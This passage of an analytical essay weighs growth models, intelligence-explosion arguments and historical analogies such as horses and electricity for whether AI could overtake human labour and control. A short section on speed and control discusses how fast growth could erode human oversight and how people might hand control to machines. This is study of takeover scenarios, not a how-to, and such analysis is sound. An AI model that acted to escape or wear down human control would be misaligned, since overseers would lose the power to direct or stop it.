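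Hanson started from estimates of gross world product, the world economy's total yearly output, that the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population figures. There are no records of output from the Stone Age, but for most of history people lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to output. For the period before 10,000 BC, he replaced DeLong's figures with two newer population estimates of ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The finished series had 54 points.

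He then fitted a sum of exponentials to the series:

Y(t) = Σᵢ cᵢ·2^(t/Tᵢ)

Here Y is world output at time t, cᵢ is the size of mode i at the start, and Tᵢ is the time it takes to double. A fast-growing mode that starts very small adds almost nothing for a long time and then overtakes the others. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the formula, taken literally, means industry was already growing among humanity's apelike ancestors two million years ago, in amounts too small to see.

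The best fit had four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson found no historical meaning for the 58-year mode, which seemed to appear only because a plain sum switches between modes too abruptly. He therefore preferred a second version, with three modes and an extra parameter for how gradually each gives way to the next. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode, although this growth is measured in brain size rather than output.

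| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson wrote in the abstract of the final version that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

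The evidence supports this forecast only weakly. It rests on three ratios, and only two of them compare one kind of economy with another. The third compares an economy with the size of animals' brains. The four-mode version gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about eighteen days to four years. The date of the next transition is even less certain. When Hanson assumed that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next takes over, two of his three dates were 1976 and 1996, which had already passed. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. He also tested the four-mode version and the version he preferred on data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold.

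The preferred version has also done badly on a later date, 2020, when the industrial mode was due to draw level with the older ones. For that year the formula gives a growth rate equal to the average of the old and new rates, or between 5 and 6 per cent a year. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of less than 4 per cent a year.

The estimate that half a million people were alive in 750,000 BC, one of the two early population figures, is also doubtful. Roodman traced it to a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, which multiplied the number of people per square kilometre by the area they lived in. The product should have been nearly ten million, and when Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that he had made a mistake. If ten million people were alive then, the population must have fallen by more than half before farming began, and there was no steady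 foraging mode. More likely, the size of the population at that date is unknown.

### A small sector that doubles every year

By Hanson's arithmetic, anyone watching economic totals for the next growth mode would notice it late. In one of his illustrations, the new mode first noticeably affects world growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

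A less extreme example works the same way. Suppose one sector produces 0.1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. The sector overtakes the rest when 0.1 × 2ⁿ = 99.9 × 1.03ⁿ, where n is the number of years, which happens after about 10.4 years.

| Year | Sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
|---|---|---|
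| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 43% | 45% |
| 11 | 60% | 61% |

For the first three or four years, the extra growth is smaller than the ordinary difference between a good year and a bad one. So steady growth in world output today does not rule out a takeover within about ten years. Economists would have to look at individual sectors to detect one early.

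But Hanson observes that processes that grow faster than the economy almost always slow down once the economy's size limits them. When he wrote, computing power had doubled every year or two for decades, but it had not come to make up most of the economy, because its price fell about as fast as its quantity rose. The example of a sector that doubles every year assumes that buyers keep paying the same price per unit as output grows.

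### Growth that rises with size

Other researchers see a single, continuous acceleration where Hanson sees separate modes. Their model makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Growth is exponential at rate s if B is zero and superexponential if B is above zero, meaning the percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger. The usual explanation for superexponential growth is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, so a larger population gains more from each discovery.

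Any B above zero has a strange consequence. Since the growth rate is the yearly increase divided by y, the equation becomes dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), and its solution is

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

where y₀ is output today. The right-hand side shrinks steadily until it reaches zero, and at that moment y is infinite. This happens after 1/(B × g) years, where g is today's growth rate. With B = 0.55 and growth of 3 per cent, that is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13 and the third 9, and infinitely many further doublings fit into the remaining 20. If B is zero, the formula divides by zero and output never becomes infinite.

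In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the day as a joke, but the formula did fit the data. Population growth then peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as Roodman (2020) relates in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

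Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the model to output instead of population. His series runs from 10,000 BC, when four million people each produced about 400 dollars' worth a year, to 2019, when world output was 73.6 trillion dollars. He added chance to the equation, so that a plague or an early invention affects all later output. He estimated B at 0.55 and put the median date of infinite output at 2047. That is 28 years after 2019, rather than 61, because the fitted curve has the economy already growing by about 6.5 per cent a year, well above the actual rate.

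Roodman takes the result as a sign that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He does not expect infinite output, which the laws of physics forbid. He thinks the economy might expand enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or might collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output accelerated as before until the resources ran out, then fell to zero.

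His own tests also show where the model fails. He fitted it to the data up to 1700, simulated thousands of histories from then to 1820, and found that real output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even when the fit included the earlier growth, and since 1990 it has repeatedly been surprisingly low. The Industrial Revolution was therefore more of a break with the past than a smooth acceleration allows. The model fits income per person even less well, and in half of the simulated histories for that series, income had become infinite by 6600 BC.

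### Garfinkel's critique and Roodman's reply

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the data behind the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the first farmers to the twentieth century. The economist Michael Kremer had supported this claim in a well-known 1993 paper. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used before, and found that the best-grounded series fitted the claim slightly poorly.

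Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He argues that a single change from one kind of economy to another explains the data at least as well. He also thinks Kremer's theory overstates the role of innovation in growth before industrialisation, since farmers could produce more simply by clearing more land.

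Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. If B = 1, the growth rate rises in exact proportion to size, but modelled output becomes infinite for any B above zero. Evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against Roodman's own estimate of 0.55, which was about half of Kremer's.

His other reply was that a model is testable only when its author says how the errors behave, for example that each one is independent of the last. Any curve drawn through population figures leaves gaps between the curve and the data, which can be called noise. If the noise may take any form, then every curve fits, including the outline of the Manhattan skyline. If the errors are assumed to be independent, a curve that goes flat in 1950 while population keeps rising fits badly, because it leaves a long run of errors on the same side, which independent errors would hardly ever produce. Hanson never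 said how the errors in his model behave. His formula came closer to the data than a smooth acceleration did, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 10 per cent, but it also had more parameters to adjust, and without a description of the errors nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from those extra parameters.

Roodman's model fails the test he proposes because its errors come in runs, high through the nineteenth century and low in recent decades. He acknowledges this, and considers it a merit of a model with a stated error process that its shortcomings can be measured.

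His logic is right, but the data are still weak. He checked whether errors in the ancient figures mattered by shrinking or enlarging all of them, by a factor that reached nearly three for the earliest, and B moved only between 0.49 and 0.62. But this check moves every early figure in the same direction, so it doesn't test for errors that differ from one century to the next, which are the kind that would hide or create a trend. The scholars who compiled the population estimates also filled gaps based on their beliefs about the economy of the time, so some of the apparent pattern may come from those beliefs.

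The dispute matters less for the future than it seems to. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in separate episodes, and points out that Hanson's episodes also lead to an explosion. Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI, thinks a history of distinct modes would weaken his case for explosive growth this century without overturning it. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he admits there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern. If Garfinkel is right that the modern acceleration happened only once, the historical record cannot be used to estimate how often such accelerations recur.

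### Structural breaks

Economists test whether growth changed at a particular time by looking for a structural break, a point at which the process that generates a series changes. A statistician fits a single trend to the whole series, then fits separate trends before and after each possible date, and checks whether any split improves the fit by more than chance would. Since some date will always look best, the improvement has to pass a stricter threshold than if the statistician had chosen the date in advance. The test also needs enough data on both sides of the break, so a break that happened last year is almost impossible to confirm.

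Thomas Philippon applied this method to productivity in *Additive Growth* (2022). He found that productivity grows by a constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as economists usually assume. The percentage therefore falls over time. An index that gains two points a year grows by 2 per cent when it stands at 100 and by 1 per cent when it reaches 200. He also found that the size of the yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report evidence for the same pattern in the United States that is strong even for someone who starts out thinking it unlikely.

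On this account, the growth rate falls towards zero unless a break raises it, so growth does not explode. A review of Philippon's work, published on the blog The Roots of Progress, notes that he attributes each break to a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. The 1930s fit the electrification of factories and the early 1800s fit the railways, but the break in the 1600s has no clear cause. Philippon suggests that the chance of a break in any year is between 0.5 and 1 per cent, which would mean one every century or two. The reviewer finds this unsatisfying because it leaves open how large the jumps are and whether they are becoming more frequent.

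AI could be the next break, but the statistics would be equally consistent with a larger yearly step, like the one around 1930, followed by another century of slowly declining percentage growth rates.

DeLong, whose figures Hanson used, thinks people may never again see a change as profound and rapid as that of the long nineteenth century. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), he agrees with the statistician Cosma Shalizi that this period was the great rupture, which transformed work and freed many people from want.

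### Shrinking gaps between great events

Some writers look for acceleration in lists of events rather than in output. In 1947 François Meyer picked out four upswings in human development, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750, separated by about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more regular pattern in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007). He listed important events from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the present, with each gap about half as long as the one before, and found that the gaps shrink to zero around 2040.

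Events on a list like this can appear to come faster even if history is not accelerating, because people remember more of the recent past and think it more important. If a historian chooses one great event from the last ten years, one from the ten years before that, one from the previous twenty and one from the previous forty, the gaps between them will shrink towards the present, whatever happened. The same rule applied in 1500 would have made history seem to converge on the sixteenth century.

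Schmidhuber raises this objection himself. He suggests that people and societies may give equal space in memory to ever longer stretches of the past, which would explain why prophets so often think the end is near. To avoid this bias, a researcher would have to fix the criteria for an important event before looking at the dates, and apply them equally to ancient Egypt and to the last twenty years. Output figures have their own faults, but researchers don't choose which years to include by how important they seem.

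### Why AI might restart the acceleration

Growth may have sped up for thousands of years, but income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains both patterns with one mechanism. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop ended in rich countries from about 1880, when families had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer led to more people producing ideas.

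AI could close the loop between output and ideas again. If machines could replace human workers in both production and research, extra output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas. Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, asked whether this could lead by 2100 to explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. At that rate the economy would double in less than three years.

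A second route to fast growth is to build more machines, which does not depend on new ideas. A factory owner who buys more machines today soon runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If machines could do the operators' work, this limit would disappear. Suppose an economy's machines produce a third of their own value every year, their owners reinvest 30 per cent of the proceeds, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines and the economy's output then both grow by 5 per cent a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 15 per cent, and if it doubles again, to 35 per cent.

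Hanson considers this the most likely cause of the next growth mode. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks or months, while the supply of workers grows far more slowly. Machines that could replace nearly all workers might let the whole economy double every month or so.

Davidson also argues that, without a good explanation of why growth sped up in the past, it would be rash to rule out another increase. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. By contrast, all the economists in a survey he cites thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year to 2100. But the survey had given them twentieth-century growth rates and nothing about earlier history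 or AI. Davidson concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain. He says the same of stagnation, because population growth is slowing and growth in the number of researchers will eventually slow too.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case again in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They give three reasons to expect explosive growth. The number of AI workers can increase as output grows, it can increase very quickly, and automating many tasks within a short time would itself produce a surge. They then consider nine objections and judge that most are unlikely to be decisive. They still think high confidence is unwarranted, mainly because nobody knows how governments would respond, how quickly automation would proceed, or how tightly physical production would limit growth.

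### Bottlenecks and knife edges

Physical limits are the best reason to doubt an explosion. If a project takes 100 days and machines can do 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the project still takes ten days. It gets only ten times faster, however much the machines improve. An economy has the same limit if people must still do a tenth of the work and nobody can make do with less of that work.

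This rules out endless acceleration but still allows substantial growth. A tenfold increase in output over nine years would average nearly 30 per cent a year. The ceiling would also rise each time someone automated one of the remaining tasks. Whether growth stalls therefore depends on how easily buyers and firms can do without whatever stays scarce, such as land, energy, human attention, or time for experiments. One objection Davidson lists is that no part of the economy has yet grown explosively.

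In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether growth was about to take off. He argued that this would happen only if information substituted easily for everything else, so that buyers spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. His tests suggested that a singularity was not near. His data predate the present generation of AI, but economists could repeat the tests on new figures.

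Critics also object that explosive models depend on special assumptions. In the example of machines that operate machines, growth stays at 5 per cent only if output rises in exact proportion to the number of machines. If each doubling of machines raises output by only 90 per cent, because land or ore runs short, growth fades unless technology makes up the difference.

The same complaint applies to ordinary theories of steady growth. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, notes that they typically need a "knife-edge" strength of spillover from one innovator to the next, and that observations of firms and products do not confirm such an exact value. In the superexponential formula, steady growth needs B to be exactly zero. Roodman similarly argues that standard models produce constant growth only because economists assume it at the start. Yet the richest economies have grown at a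 roughly constant rate for over a century. The knife edge is a reason to doubt that 2 per cent growth will last for ever, but it does not show whether growth will speed up or slow down, and a B slightly above zero would hardly matter. If B were 0.01 and growth started at 3 per cent, output would take about 3,300 years to become infinite.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, the British statistician whose forecast for the year 2000 failed, gave a much shorter argument in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, causing an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make",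 provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

A machine that is better than humans at designing machines will, by definition, design a better one than humans could. But the new machine may not be much better than the one that designed it, and designing it may take a long time.

The philosopher David Chalmers developed the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished human-level AI, AI beyond the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that each would lead to the next unless something prevented it, such as a disaster, a limit on what minds can do, or a decision by people or machines to stop. The step to the last stage requires what he called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.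 Without it, machines could keep improving forever and never become much more intelligent. If one generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the one after by 2.5, and so on, the total improvement will never exceed about 21 per cent.

Nick Bostrom recast the question in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply nearly all the effort at first. The system itself starts to supply most of it at a point Bostrom called the crossover. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. He thought the transition was more likely to last minutes, days or months than decades.

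David Thorstad attacked this step in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for half a century, but by the 2010s each doubling took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that a process with many stages moves only as fast as its slowest stage, that chips and energy run into physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in what computers can do. He finds that Chalmers and Bostrom offer little evidence that self-improvement would overcome these obstacles, and thinks such an extraordinary claim needs a lot of it.

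AI has improved very quickly since Thorstad first made these arguments, which is some evidence against a general slowdown. But developers were also rapidly adding chips, money and staff over the same years, so this progress does not show how far research by machines would go without those increases.

Good and Thorstad disagree about how fast the difficulty of research rises compared with the capacity to do it, which researchers could in principle measure. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its research ability takes one and a half times as much work as the last. After each doubling it works twice as fast, so the next takes three-quarters as long. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many fit into four years. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the next takes one and a half times as long and progress slows down, so automating AI research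 completely would not guarantee an explosion.

Davidson took up this question in a 2026 model with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. They treat research as a network in which progress in one field can raise the productivity of research in others, so that several weak feedback loops may add up to a strong one. With the same invented numbers as before, each doubling of software efficiency takes three times as much work as the last, and so does each doubling of chip speed, so progress in either field alone would slow down. But if both double together, the AI can run programs that are twice as efficient on chips that are twice as fast, and do four times as much research. The next pair of doublings then takes three-quarters as long as the last, so progress accelerates.

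This answers part of Thorstad's objection, because ideas can get harder to find in every field while research as a whole still speeds up. It does less to answer his point about the slowest stage. Programmers can install better software overnight, but a chip factory takes years to build, and the second loop cannot run faster than the factories. Software alone might still improve a great deal before the lack of new chips stopped it.

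Hanson has a different reason for doubt. Only about five jumps in growth have ever happened, even counting the evolution of genomes and brains, so he thinks nearly all feedback loops must fail to produce one. Denser cities, for example, encourage innovation, which lets people build taller and so denser cities, but no explosion has followed. He sees intelligence leading to more intelligence as one of thousands of such loops. The comparison is a little unfair, since improving research affects every other kind of progress and making buildings taller does not. But he is right that imagining a feedback loop is much easier than showing that it is strong.

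### Speed and control

Even if all these forecasts came true, they would not show that machines had replaced humans as the dominant agents. The growth models have terms for output, capital, workers and ideas, but not for who gives the orders. Good's argument ends with machines far more intelligent than any person, but by adding a condition about their docility, he concedes that intelligence alone does not determine who controls them.

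Faster growth makes human control harder. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year, so by the time a parliament's annual budget ran out, the economy it was written for would be less than a millionth the size of the current one. People could not approve individual decisions at that pace, but they might still set the goals, own the proceeds and keep the power to stop the machines, as long as they could tell what the machines were doing and the machines obeyed.

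Vinge's argument from growth to machine dominance depends on his further premise that rivalry would make people give up those powers. That premise may well be true, but it concerns how firms and governments delegate decisions, and they could hand over control in the same way in an economy growing by 2 per cent a year or not at all.

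## Comparisons with farming, industry, electricity and horses

People who disagree about whether machines will displace humans often disagree about which part of the past to compare with the present. A historical comparison counts as evidence only if the people making it can name a cause that the two cases share, show that it produced the outcome in the old case, show that it is present now, and account for any differences that might stop it from working the same way again. Researchers who test drugs on mice reason like this. They identify the chemical process that a drug blocks, check that blocking it cures the mice, confirm that people have the same process, and then consider doses and side effects, the stage at which many drugs fail. Many comparisons between AI and the past fail at the first step, because nobody has said what the shared cause is.

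### Farming and industry

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, separates general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and the digital computer change economies, armies and politics gradually and unevenly, because many obstacles slow their adoption. Garfinkel thinks AI is starting to become a general-purpose technology. It would be revolutionary only if it eventually replaced human labour in most fields, and its closest historical parallels would then be the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

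Neither of those parallels meets his condition. Farming and industry both gave people more work to do, and populations grew. But each also removed a tight limit on output, as labour-replacing AI could. A field could feed many more people than the same area of forest, and coal supplied far more energy than muscles, water wheels and firewood. If the supply of human labour is now the tightest limit, machines that replaced it could have an equally large effect. However, workers became more useful when land and energy became less scarce, and they would become less necessary if labour itself did. The comparison is a better guide to how large the change might be than to what would happen to people.

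In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure how large such a change can be. He looked for estimates of human well-being and power going back to 1000 BC and found six he could use.

| Measure | Before about 1800 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Roughly 25 to 30 years | About 36 years higher by 2000 |
| Output per person, in 1990 dollars | 90 to 200 | 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000 |
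| Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | Fell steeply |
| Energy used per person | Rose very slowly | Rose steeply |
| War-making capacity | Small changes over many centuries | Many times any earlier level |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Below 1 per cent | Rose steeply |

All six trends changed direction sharply soon after 1800. Incomes had risen and fallen before then, but those changes look flat on a chart that runs to 2000. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's people, yet it had no lasting effect on these trends.

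He found no long-run measures of happiness, trust, friendship or community. The figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. He left farming out of the comparison because it began before written records and the evidence about well-being at the time is poor. He also assumes that industrialisation caused the change in direction, though he says this is "quite plausibly wrong". Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world and no industrial revolution followed, so a capable machine was not enough on its own. Historians still disagree about what else was needed, which makes it hard to check whether the same conditions hold for AI.

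War-making capacity is the measure closest to dominance, and the people who gained it used it against other people. Power passed from foragers to farmers and their kings, then from landowners to manufacturers and from colonised peoples to European states. Humans were the agents throughout, so neither the agricultural nor the industrial revolution is an example of what the transition claim predicts.

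Averages over two centuries also hide how long a change can hurt the people who live through it. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* puts the bad phase of farming at 10,000 years and the bad phase of industry at about 100, and suggests that AI's might be even shorter but extremely severe. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the length of each phase depends on when one thinks ordinary people began to benefit. But the warning holds without a trend, because a technology can make people much better off in the end and still ruin the lives of several generations first.

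### Electricity and computing

The comparison with electricity is mainly about speed. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about another twenty years to reach half. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners first put a large motor where the steam engine had been, and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. This saved some fuel, but the large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could build single-storey factories with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Few owners would knock down a working factory to do this, so many waited until the old one wore out.

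Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, finds the same pattern with steam, which meant moving workers into factories, and computers, which meant reorganising offices. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. The economist Robert Solow complained that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Kishtainy thinks Solow was too impatient, since computing took less time than steam to raise productivity. AI has so far added only modestly to productivity, and Kishtainy expects its effect to come sooner than those of earlier technologies but to be smaller than enthusiasts predict.

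This comparison passes the first two steps well. The cause of delay is the need to reorganise, which is evident in David's factories and still exists now. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) observes that a chatbot demonstration can appear overnight, but a hospital cannot rearrange its legal liability for patients so quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also draws on past revolutions to argue that adoption will be slow.

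The differences mostly point towards faster adoption. Software needs no new wiring, and much of the equipment is already in place. Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, has argued that AI is a major development within the information technology revolution, not a new revolution. She counts five revolutions since the 1770s and dates the latest from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. If she is right, offices have already done much of the slow work, because they have computers, networks and digital records. Kishtainy disagrees with her classification and thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology in its own right, partly because it also offers a new way of finding ideas.

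Whether AI is a general-purpose technology matters for growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) note that an invention such as the light bulb speeds up productivity growth only until everyone has one. After that, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because it prompts other inventions. If AI only completed the computerisation of offices, its effect on growth would be more like the light bulb's.

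Some of the evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast is weaker than it looks. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts the internet, which took about 25 years to reach half the world's population, with generative AI, which reached hundreds of millions of users within one or two years. But opening a free chatbot on a phone you already own is much easier than buying a computer and paying for a connection, and it changes very little about how a firm works. The closest comparison for electricity would be the number of people who had seen an electric light, but electricity's economic gains came from rebuilding factories.

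Perhaps more importantly, AI might help with the reorganisation, for example by rewriting a company's old software to work with the new, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. It is unclear how much of the delay this would remove, since much of it comes from contracts, laws and people's reluctance to change jobs.

Even an exact match with electricity would be informative only about timing. Electric motors eventually drove almost every machine in almost every factory, so slow adoption is not evidence that a technology will stop short of taking over, though it does give people more time to notice what is happening. Because electricity does not make decisions, its history cannot show what happens when a technology does.

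### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won a Nobel prize for tracing how industries supply one another, compared workers with horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would gradually lose their central place in production, much as farm horses had mattered less and less until tractors replaced them.

Horses long seemed safe from being replaced by machines. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even while railways were replacing stagecoaches. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960. Other counts differ, partly because they do not all include the same animals. Albrecht gives a peak of 27.3 million in 1920 and about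 three million farm horses and mules in 1960, while Commonweal magazine gives about 20 million horses in 1915 and 4.5 million in 1959. The fall was therefore between 78 and 89 per cent.

Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* says that the decline of working horses came when one more horse was no longer worth its feed and care. Railways had left horses plenty to do, such as hauling goods to and from the stations, but lorries and tractors could do almost all of their work more cheaply. Having kept their place through earlier waves of new machines did not protect horses from machines that could do the remaining work. This is a useful reply to the argument that workers must be safe because earlier machines did not cause lasting mass unemployment.

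Productivity figures would not have been much of a warning either. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) applies the usual measure, output per worker, to a farm replacing its horses. If a farm harvests 100 tonnes a year and cuts its horses from 50 to 10 as it buys tractors, output per horse rises from two tonnes to ten. The horses appear five times as productive, even though the farm has got rid of most of them. Rising output per worker can therefore mean either that machines are helping workers or that machines have replaced most of the workers.

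It is less clear that the cause applies to people now. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that unemployment in the United States has generally stayed far below the 10 per cent it passed in 1982, when Leontief's forecast seemed to be coming true, and that median real wages have not fallen as he feared. Some of the measured effects of AI also look more like those of the railways than those of the tractor. In one large customer-support operation that Albrecht cites, staff with access to AI resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, which makes each worker more useful, at least until the AI can resolve the problems alone.

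Horses also differed from people in ways that might change the outcome. Economists most often mention that people can learn new jobs. Kishtainy uses a theory from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to explain how this has worked. Machines displace workers from some tasks, but new technologies also create tasks that people do better than machines, such as the work of telephone operators and software designers. The new tasks can take a long time to make up for the lost ones. In the early Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and wages began to keep pace only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Hand-loom weavers, whose wages had risen when spinning machines made yarn cheap, ended up working 18 hours a day for very little once power looms arrived.

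Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, nevertheless denies that this period is a template for a general-purpose technology doing major harm to workers' living standards. His dates support him on steam, because if it did little for productivity before 1830, it can hardly have caused most of the wage stagnation before then. But the weavers still lost their living to a machine, whether or not it ran on steam.

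Retraining helps only if people are better or cheaper than machines at the new tasks. When engines took over heavy work, people moved to jobs that relied more on their minds. Neither horses nor tractors could learn a job such as keeping accounts, so people had an advantage there. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the automation of cognitive tasks as one reason why AI might differ from earlier automation. An AI system that can learn a new task as quickly as a person would remove the advantage that protected workers in the past.

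Albrecht thinks the comparison still fails, because customers can spend their money elsewhere. If AI makes legal advice cheap, people have money left over for restaurants, therapists or roofers, and much of that money pays human workers. Demand for human labour would disappear only if nothing people bought required human work at any stage of production. To show how hard this would be, he supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy. If workers receive at least 30 per cent of spending on the rest, their share of the whole is at least 4.5 per cent (0.15 × 0.30).

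Albrecht's standard is too strict, because even horses did not disappear. Three million were still at work or grazing in 1960. He also gives workers' present share as 55 to 67 per cent, depending on how much software an industry buys. A fall from 60 per cent to 4.5 would be proportionally larger than the fall in the number of horses, and the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep workers' total pay the same. The economy might grow that much, and Albrecht is right that a falling share does not necessarily mean falling pay. But the 4.5 per cent follows from numbers he chose for the example, so it is not the lower limit he takes it to be.

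The better part of his case is evidence about what people buy as they get richer. Their spending has shifted from goods to services for a century, and one study he cites attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Brynjolfsson and McAfee think the wish for human company is the strongest reason to expect human labour to survive, since people go to plays and favourite bars partly for the people there. The economist Philip Trammell doubts that this will last. In Albrecht's account, Trammell points to Coca-Cola, whose share of the American fizzy drinks market fell from half to below a fifth as new drinks appeared, although many people still liked it. If AI keeps inventing things to buy, human services could lose their share in the same way. Nobody has yet tested this with a large supply of AI services that people enjoy as much as human ones.

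People also have sources of power other than work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can own capital, vote and revolt, while horses could do none of these. Leontief had also considered voting, joking in a passage quoted by the website Afflictor that if horses had been able to vote, they might have got the necessary money out of Congress. Ownership would let people live on the machines' earnings. It protects few people at present, because the poorer half of a typical society owns about 5 per cent of its wealth, but voters can spread ownership more widely. In 1976 Alaskans voted two to one for a constitutional amendment to create a fund from the state's oil revenue, and in 2014 the fund paid each eligible resident 1,884 dollars.

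These powers are real, but some, like the power to refuse orders, depend on people's work. Governments have often shared power because they needed people to pay taxes and serve in armies. Ownership and votes protect people only while courts and officials enforce them.

The comparison with horses is easiest to misread when it is applied to dominance. Farmers bred horses for work and stopped when the work ended, but employers do not decide how many people are born. Horses also never controlled farming. Farmers did, and they continued to run their farms after replacing horses with tractors. Similarly, if AI replaces human workers but people own and direct it, people will lose their work but keep control. The transition claim, in the sense of control, would be true only if people lost control as well as work.

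### Small forces that conquered empires

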